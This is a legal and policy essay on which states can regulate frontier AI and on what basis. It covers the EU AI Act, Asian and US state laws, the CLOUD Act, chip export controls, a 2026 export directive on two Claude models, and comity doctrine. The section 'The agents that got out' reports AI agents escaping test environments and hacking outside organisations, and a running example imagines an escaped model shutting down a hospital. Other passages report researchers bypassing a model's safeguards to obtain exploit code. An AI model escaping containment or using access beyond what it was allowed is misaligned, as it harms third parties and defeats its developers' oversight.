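Developers use many models internally for months before release, or never release them, and scholars disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers this use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that internal use can trigger the Act. An American developer that gives its staff in Dublin access to a new system is arguably putting it into service for its own use in the EU. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view for models. They treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*,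 reads the Act more narrowly and thinks that models used only for internal processes, or for research before commercial release, are largely exempt.

Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting only the work done before internal deployment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise reads it as covering the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company. If they are right, a model could stop being exempt long before the public hears of it.

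The exemption also fits awkwardly with the duties that begin during training. The Commission holds that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and that providers must manage systemic risk throughout. Providers should estimate a model's training compute before the run and, if it will pass 10²⁵ operations, notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. At the speeds assumed earlier for Colossus 2, a run could pass that threshold in a little over three hours, and the run in our example would finish in four days. A developer that estimated the compute just before starting could therefore finish training before the two-week deadline.

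These early duties make sense for a model that its developer plans to offer on the EU market. If the developer never offers it there, it is hard to say who the "provider" was, because the Act defines a provider partly by what it places on the market or puts into service.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 4 applies the act to conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users in Korea, whether or not anything is sold there. The wording resembles the clause on foreign conduct in Korea's competition statute. In a 2014 ruling on an air cargo cartel, Korea's Supreme Court limited that clause to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable, which is nearly the same test the United States adopted in 1982. If Korean courts read the AI law the same way, they will face the difficulties described earlier with misused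 models and chains of intermediaries.

The Korean law has the broadest reach of any in the table, but its duties fall mainly on businesses that provide AI or offer products and services built on it. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria in a decree, its developer must manage risks across the system's lifecycle. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there if they pass any of several thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small sum for frontier developers, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

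China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, attach to placing a service on the market. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the national internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. China can do this from its own territory without having to collect a fine or get help from the company's home state.

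China has a separate rule in its Cybersecurity Law for attacks from abroad, which blocking a service doesn't stop. Since January 2026, the rule has covered foreign organisations whose activities endanger the country's network security. It applies based on where the effects are felt, so it can cover attackers with no Chinese customers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The plan has to cover the developer's internal use of its models, so the law applies even before a model is released. Pistillo contrasts this with the AI Act,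 which doesn't clearly mention internal use.

The statute has no general clause limiting it to developers in California or models offered there. This makes little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but it would matter for a company that trained its model in Texas and used it only there.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes much of its structure from SB 53 but adds a territorial condition. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model could meet this condition because engineers in Manhattan built it, because New Yorkers use it or because it runs in a data centre near Buffalo. Covering a model because of where it runs would make the Act partly a compute-location rule. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53.

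The US Constitution limits how far a single state can reach, but less than many companies had hoped. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork California eats comes from other states, so producers argued that it was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and Indiana. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a great many ordinary state laws have such effects. The justices disagreed about whether courts should weigh the burden on interstate trade against the law's local benefits, but a majority rejected the producers' claim on that point too.

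A state can therefore set conditions on products sold within it, even if companies elsewhere have to change how they make them. *Ross* doesn't protect a state law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state, and the opinion distinguished an earlier case of that kind. New York's condition makes its law easier to defend. If California applied SB 53 to the Texan company, the company could object that nothing it did had reached California, an objection the pork producers could not make.

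### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what they would attach to.

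Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Because the requirement applies at release, it is closest to market placement. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and its evaluations would concern the developers of frontier models, so it is mainly person-based. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is also person-based. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, whether or not the victims had bought anything from the developer.

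How far any of these bills would reach abroad depends on whether its final wording overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality. The wording matters most for the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would otherwise raise the question that divided the justices in *Abitron*.

### Copyright rules for training abroad

The pork case has a close European parallel. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to online works copy them for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The provider's policy must include a way to identify and respect these opt-outs.

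Recital 106 applies this duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Suppose a French newspaper opts out, and the developer in the running example copies its articles in state B, where this is lawful. If the developer then offers the model in the EU, the Commission can still object that it ignored the opt-out.

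The objection is that copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs copying within its borders, and the developer made no copies in France. Quintais writes that it is uncertain whether a company can release a model in the EU if it fully complied with local law when training it, but that law differs from the EU's. The paper was written for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google. A company can adjust a chatbot's interface for European customers, but it can't easily remove millions of articles from a model it has already trained, so a rule on which models can enter the market also governs how companies train them.

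The Commission's best reply is that it isn't enforcing copyright in B. The AI Act is public law modelled on product safety rules, while copyright gives private owners the right to sue. Article 53 gives the newspaper no claim in B, and the developer may train as it likes if it sells elsewhere. California could similarly argue that Iowa farmers may raise pigs as they like if they sell the pork elsewhere.

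That reply is reasonable, but its legal basis in EU law is weak. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with "Union law on copyright", and if Union law doesn't govern copying outside the EU, a developer could argue that it had nothing to comply with. The sentence that extends the duty to foreign training is in a recital, which helps courts interpret an article but can't create a duty by itself.

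A state could use the same technique for safety by refusing entry to any model whose developer had not tested it for dangerous capabilities during training, even if the training took place abroad. The developer would then have a commercial reason to run the tests long before release, unless it planned to use the model only internally.

### The agents that got out

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August, days after the OpenAI incident. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*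 quotes a European association of small technology companies that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and a company can be fined solely for refusing a request for information. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Euronews that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

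The Commission started by asking developers for information. By early September it had confirmed requests to some developers of the most advanced models without naming them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, after the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One topic was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

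On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

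The Act may not cover either incident, because both happened during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) sets out both positions from the Euronews report, which also noted that the OpenAI incident had affected customers in the EU.

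The official's argument adds an effects test to a law based on market placement. Nothing in Article 2 makes an effect on the EU market a ground for applying the rules on general-purpose models. The closest wording is in the definition of systemic risk, which mentions a significant impact on the Union market and foreseeable harm to public security. But that definition applies only once a model is covered, when it determines which risks the provider must manage.

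Article 2(1)(c) doesn't help much either. It covers only systems, and although the agent's commands were arguably output "used" on computers in Europe, recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the Union. The exception for testing in real-world conditions also doesn't fit well. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an agent leaving a test environment against its developer's wishes.

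The Commission has better arguments, but they depend on facts that the companies know best:

- **An earlier version was already on sale.** The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the escaped agent shared its pre-training run with a model that Europeans could already use, the provider had arguably placed that model on the market, and the testing exemption no longer applied.
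- **The company was already using the model internally.** If staff were relying on it for work essential to a product sold in the EU, the guidelines would treat it as on the market, whatever else the company was testing.
- **The failure was in the risk assessment.** People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This is plausible for a model that the developer later releases in the EU, since the duty to manage risk runs through its whole lifecycle. For a model that never reaches the EU, it leads back to the exemption.

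The first of these seems most promising, because developers often build several releases on one pre-training run and the Commission can check this in their records. It would also let the Commission avoid claiming a general power over testing. A court might still find the guidelines' idea of a "model" too broad, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Even if the Act applied, the Commission might struggle to impose a fine. The duties on providers of new models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies could argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct. Its case would be stronger if their safeguards were still inadequate after that date, or if they withheld information from then on.

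Suppose that, in the running example, the developer is testing an unreleased model in B when it escapes and shuts down the hospital in F. If F had copied the EU's rules and the developer had never offered this model in F, those rules would not apply to the developer just because the hospital is there. If the developer sold an older model in F, the regulator would have a company to question and assets from which to collect fines, but the duties would still apply to each model separately. Under Korea's wording, F could at least start from the harm, though it would have to identify a duty that the developer had broken.

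Other laws may fill part of the gap. EU countries must claim jurisdiction over criminal attacks on computers in their territory, even if the attacker is abroad. But the offence requires intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the attack. The hospital could also sue for negligence. California's law covers internal use, but developers must report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. Under that rule, even a developer in San Francisco might not have to report an agent that only copied the hospital's files, though the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

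## Regulating by nationality, company and supply chain

The choice between regulating data centres and regulating effects leaves out some of the grounds for jurisdiction that governments use most. The United States has more power over frontier AI than any other country, but it seldom bases its use of that power on where a data centre is or where harm occurs. It gives orders to companies it controls, restricts chips made with American technology, and in June 2026 restricted two AI models according to the nationality of their users.

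### From the server to the company

After a dispute about one person's emails, the basis of American law on data shifted from the server's location to control over the company. In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's messages in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the messages in Dublin because it stored customers' messages near the country they had named when signing up. Its staff could have copied them without leaving the United States, but Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant has no force in Ireland.

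The Second Circuit agreed with Microsoft in 2016, using *Morrison*'s approach to the presumption against extraterritoriality. Congress had not clearly extended the statute abroad, so the court considered the statute's focus, which it decided was the customer's privacy. The court reasoned that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would fetch the emails. The government argued that the handover mattered more, and that would have happened in the United States. Microsoft did not check the country that customers named, so under the ruling an American drug dealer could have put his emails beyond the reach of a US warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

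The location of a server looked even less meaningful in Google's case, because its system split files into pieces and moved them between countries automatically. An email's location could change from one day to the next. In 2017 several lower courts elsewhere in the country ordered Google to hand over such data anyway.

The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, before the Court ruled. The Act requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether they keep it in the United States or abroad. The government obtained a new warrant, and in April the Court declared the case moot.

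The CLOUD Act applies to any provider over which American courts have jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company with enough business in the country, so it doesn't depend strictly on nationality. In the running example, state C could copy the Act and make its cloud company produce the usage records of the cluster in B, which would show how much computation the developer had used. C would need a different statute to stop the training run, because the Act only compels companies to disclose data. B would also be more likely to object to a foreign government shutting down a data centre on its soil than to one reading a copy of the records.

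### How much American companies run abroad

The reach of such a statute would depend on how many foreign data centres a state's companies operate. Aris Richardson of the research organisation RAND and colleagues tried to measure this in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries during 2024 with an AI search tool, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. For each project they recorded its operator, meaning whoever ran the site or provided the cloud service.

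| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other countries) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because they run the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment is proportional to capacity, the United States could claim jurisdiction over

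0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

of the total. Epoch AI's customs data, which covers AI chips specifically, would push the figure higher. If American companies operate 56% of the AI compute outside the United States and China, and nothing in China, American jurisdiction covers 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) ≈ 82%.

Both results are rough. The study counts planned data centres that may never be built, and its data ends in the third quarter of 2024. Public information on Chinese projects is scarce, so the study probably understates China's share. More than a third of the investment has no identified operator, and it is unclear which way this skews the results. Among investment with a known operator, the American share is about 75%, but planned projects often haven't announced an operator yet, and some may choose local ones.

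The figures also measure potential claims. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with the host countries before using operators this way, as it has over data since the CLOUD Act.

### The developer as the target

A state can also regulate the developer itself. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply frontier AI rules to companies that meet a test such as yearly spending on AI research and development, while most existing proposals look at the training compute of each model. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a developer does across all its models, such as how it protects its secrets and how it uses models it hasn't released.

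Regulating companies that spend above a threshold avoids some of the problems described in earlier sections. A developer is still one company if it splits a training run between two states, and it can still be regulated if its model never reaches the market. The threshold would also spare a small firm that trains one large model and then stops. But a small firm might someday build a dangerous model cheaply, or strip the safeguards from another developer's model, without spending enough to be covered.

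Like a compute threshold, a spending test does not by itself give a state authority over a company. If State F declared that its law covers every company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research, it would still have no authority over the developer in A. The United States can use a spending test because most leading developers are American.

### Where the chips came from

A chip supplier's home state can influence data centres that none of its companies operate. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information on the chips.

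Washington's main tool for controlling such chips abroad is the foreign direct product rule. A company in California might design a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes with American machines and software, and a dealer might then ship it to a data centre in D. The chip never passes through the United States. Under the rule, American export controls can still apply, depending on two questions:

1. Is the chip the direct product of certain American technology or software, or does it come from a factory whose essential equipment is?
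2. Is this kind of chip, going to this buyer or country, one that the rule covers?

If both answers are yes, the dealer needs a licence from the US Commerce Department. The rule dates from 1959, but it became far more important in 2020, when the department used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. American officials can enforce the rule without inspecting the factory or stopping the ship, because a chipmaker that ignores it risks losing the American machines, software and customers it depends on. Western European governments rejected a similar claim of authority in 1982, when the United States tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

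The most ambitious use of this power was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days. The rule let close allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and limited sales to almost everyone else. Without special authorisation, a country in the middle group could import roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027, less than a twentieth of what Colossus 2 had in August 2026.

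The Diffusion Rule also controlled weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including weights that a company had trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Suppose that A, B, C and D are all foreign countries and the developer trained its model in B on American-designed chips. Copying the weights from B to D could then have required an American licence, although no American company had trained the model or hosted it. (The rule made exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries.)

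In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its formal status has been unclear since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed country-by-country deals as one possible form. In August 2026, Washington significantly relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

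### Renting chips abroad

Export controls have a large gap because a company barred from buying a chip can often rent one. The customer sends a job over the internet to a data centre in a third country and gets the results back. The chip doesn't move, and the customer receives no controlled technology or source code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access is not an export. Cloud companies have organised their compliance around that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

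The Remote Access Security Act would change this by adding remote access to the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill text in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person who reaches a controlled item over a network from another location, whether the access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The Commerce Department could then require a licence for renting out a chip, as it does for selling one. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the department would first have to determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

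The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. In June it was still with the Senate's banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. A separate Senate version, which the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) announced in December 2025, covers only access through cloud infrastructure. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

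The difference could matter for AI models as well as chips. The House text covers any controlled "item", so if the department put a frontier model on its control list, using it to answer a foreigner's question might need a licence. The Senate text seems aimed at people renting computing power and probably wouldn't cover that.

In late June two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said China should not dodge controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", as *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reported. By then the department had already acted as though it could control remote access without a new law.

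### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the government about the findings.

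On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to transfer it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

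The letter cited two legal grounds, a provision of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing this, but found no precedent for applying the regulation to foreigners from every country.

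To reach people inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a deemed export. Under its regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled designs to a Canadian colleague, the law treats her as having exported them to Canada.

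Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. That evening, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

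On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government. Legion had built its platform on Fable. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, arguing, among other things, that the directive went beyond what the export control statute allows.

Three days later the department let a list of trusted American organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos again. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, but not users of Fable. On 30 June a further letter said a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day.

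Anthropic made concessions in the process. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access, before broad release, to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards.

A state therefore obtained changes to a frontier model's safeguards within three weeks, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But it is doubtful that the state chose the right target. In Anthropic's own tests, every model tried, including the company's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

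In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Since the June directive, a developer that considers refusing has to take into account that it might receive a similar letter.

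### Whether answering a question is an export

The Commerce Department's letter covered taking the models out of the country and releasing them to foreigners. Neither describes ordinary use very well, because when someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights can stay on a server in the United States and only the answer crosses the border.

The department's authority over foreigners inside the United States depends on a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department itself explained in its 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The pending bill on remote access also weakens the government's case, since Congress would hardly need to add a power the department already had.

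The government would probably reply that access can amount to a transfer through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way, and the department could cite those accusations against the company.

Distillation is a real way for abilities to leave the country, but Harvard Law Review argues that this risk shouldn't turn ordinary access to a model into a release. It bases the argument on a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a skilled person can, with difficulty, work back from it to something like the source code that programmers write.

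The government has a better argument based on what the model writes. Information needed to make a controlled product can itself be controlled technology, whether a person or a machine produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to defeat the safeguards. In at least one category of defence equipment, every model produced information that arms export rules would probably cover, though the testers didn't build anything to see whether it was accurate. Under this argument, the developer is the exporter and could face civil liability even if a user got the information by deliberately bypassing the safeguards.

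That would support a rule about particular answers, such as working designs for a missile guidance system. It doesn't support the June letter very well. The department restricted the models as a whole, including harmless answers such as explaining French grammar to a student in Lyon, and never identified a controlled product that the models' answers would help someone make.

The department also cited its power to control emerging technologies. That power may let it add a new technology to the list quickly, but it doesn't settle whether giving somebody an answer counts as exporting that technology. The government's case was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since anyone given the weights has the model itself.

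So the department probably exceeded its authority over ordinary users. It lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, but by then Anthropic had been obeying them since the first evening. A company in that position has to weigh its chance of winning in court against the penalties for violations and the consequences of fighting a government it needs for other things.

### Territory, effects or something else

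It is more useful to classify these powers by the fact that makes each one apply than by how they are enforced. Every state enforces its laws, including laws based on effects, through people and assets in its territory. The United States, for example, can punish Anthropic or Microsoft because both have offices, managers and bank accounts there. One could call all of these powers territorial for that reason, but that wouldn't distinguish one kind of rule from another.

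The CLOUD Act bases jurisdiction on a company's control over data. A compute-location rule would not have covered the emails in Dublin, and the government didn't need to show that they had caused harm in the United States. When the company is American, its nationality is an accepted ground for ordering it to produce the data. Orders to foreign providers are harder to justify on that ground and depend more on the provider's presence or business in the United States.

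Deemed-export rules take a territorial form by treating a conversation with a foreign national in Boston as if it had crossed a border. This fiction matters in American law because the department's powers depend on the word "export". It matters less in international law, which lets a state tell its own company whom to serve from computers on the state's soil. Congress could have authorised the same shutdown with a rule based on where the computers are, at least for copies of the models inside the United States.

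The foreign direct product rule is the hardest to classify. A chip has no nationality in international law, and a Taiwanese factory selling to a buyer in D is neither American nor in America. The United States could argue that it is protecting its security, or that advanced chips in the wrong hands will eventually have effects on its own territory. In practice, the rule works like market placement in reverse. The United States sets conditions for companies that want to keep buying American technology, much as the EU does for companies that want to sell in Europe.

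These hooks are therefore a separate kind, and few states can use them effectively. If state F has no frontier developer, large cloud company or supplier that chipmakers need, it can still give orders to its own citizens, but the attacker in E isn't one of them.

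## Comity and blocking laws in past conflicts between states

A state that applies its law abroad often comes into conflict with another state. Its courts may then hold back out of comity, which Karst's *Comity, Judicial* describes as voluntary deference to another government's acts for the sake of cooperation and reciprocity. A court shows comity when it enforces a foreign judgment that it could have ignored, or when it declines to apply its own state's law to something done abroad. American judges have used the idea loosely, and Childress criticises them for neglecting its origins in conflict of laws, the field that decides which state's law governs a dispute.

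### Comity and its neighbours

Lawyers in these cases often rely on other doctrines that sound similar. Suppose the hospital in F sues the developer from A in a court that follows American practice.

- **The act of state doctrine** keeps a court from ruling on the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. If A had seized the developer's records, the court would not decide whether the seizure was lawful. In *Sabbatino* (1964), a case about sugar from companies that Cuba had nationalised, the US Supreme Court based the doctrine on the courts' reluctance to interfere in foreign policy.
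- **Foreign sovereign compulsion** is a defence for a company whose government forced it to break another state's law. The developer might argue that A had ordered it to remove a safeguard. Courts have usually wanted proof that it risked serious punishment for refusing, and some have also asked whether it tried to get the order relaxed.
- **A true conflict** exists when obeying one state's law means breaking another's. If F requires the developer to send its weights for testing and A forbids it to send them abroad, the developer can't obey both. If A merely allows it to keep them secret, it can.

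A true conflict gives a court a reason to show comity, but it doesn't settle the case. Judges disagree about whether a court can show comity for any other reason.

### Weighing the interests

Timberlane, an Oregon lumber company, had taken over a failed sawmill in Honduras. It alleged that Bank of America, which had a stake in two rival firms, conspired with others to keep Timberlane's lumber out of the United States. According to Timberlane, the bank used the mill's old debts to have Honduran courts freeze Timberlane's property, and the conspirators got its local manager jailed on false charges.

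In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1977, first decided in December 1976), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial court that had dismissed the case partly under the act of state doctrine. It reasoned that court orders a private party had obtained in Honduras were not a policy of the Honduran state. The court also thought the effects test "incomplete because it fails to consider other nations' interests". The test had hardly restrained the American government. By May 1973 the Justice Department had brought 248 antitrust cases involving foreign trade and had not lost one for lack of jurisdiction over the conduct.

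Judge Herbert Choy therefore added a step. Once a plaintiff had shown an effect on American commerce and a large enough injury, the court should ask whether American interests were strong enough, compared with those of other states, to justify applying American law. It should weigh:

- how far American law conflicts with foreign law or policy
- the parties' nationality and main places of business
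- how likely each state is to secure compliance
- the size of the effects in the United States compared with elsewhere
- whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce
- whether they could have foreseen the harm
- how much of the important conduct took place in the United States

Timberlane won the right to continue its suit, but the trial court weighed the factors and dismissed it again in 1983. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 1984, a decade after the original dismissal.

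### Whether a company can obey both laws

Two courts soon applied the *Timberlane* factors to the same case and reached opposite results. Nineteen American states and many private plaintiffs alleged that reinsurers in London, which insure insurance companies, had conspired to deny reinsurance to certain environmental policies and so drive them off the American market. The plaintiffs relied on effects, arguing that conduct in London had harmed buyers in America. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The trial judge dismissed the claims because of the conflict with British policy. The Ninth Circuit found that every factor except that conflict favoured hearing the case.

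In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court did not weigh the list of comity factors. Justice David Souter, writing for them, asked only whether there was a true conflict between British and American law. He found none because the reinsurers did not claim that British law required anything American law prohibited. He left open whether a court could ever decline an antitrust case about foreign conduct out of comity.

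Justice Scalia and three others dissented. They would have used a similar list, from the 1987 Restatement, to judge whether applying American law was reasonable. The reinsurers were British and had acted mainly in London, and Britain had a strong interest in regulating them. But *Throwback Thursday*, by a former clerk who worked on the case, points out that Scalia quoted the parts of the list that favoured Britain and left out parts that favoured the United States, including substantial effects there.

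A test that judges can steer so easily gives a company little guidance. In *Empagran*, the Supreme Court called case-by-case weighing too complex to be workable, and the 2018 Restatement found that international law doesn't require it. Souter's question is easier to answer, but it gives no weight to a state's decision to permit something. If A debated AI for years and chose to leave frontier models unregulated, a court in F following Souter would see no conflict in applying F's safety rules to A's developer. A would have a stronger case if it passed a law requiring what F forbids.

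### Vitamin C

In 2005 American buyers sued four Chinese manufacturers for fixing the price of vitamin C exports. The companies largely accepted that they had coordinated prices but said Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them, in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The argument succeeded, though the case took sixteen years.

The trial court didn't accept this. Three groups of defendants settled for a total of $33.5 million, and in 2013 a jury found against the rest, leading to an award of almost $148 million after tripling. The Second Circuit overturned the award in 2016, ruling that American courts must accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), holding that courts should consider such an account carefully but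 aren't bound by it. There was reason for caution in this case because China had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it had stopped administering vitamin C exports.

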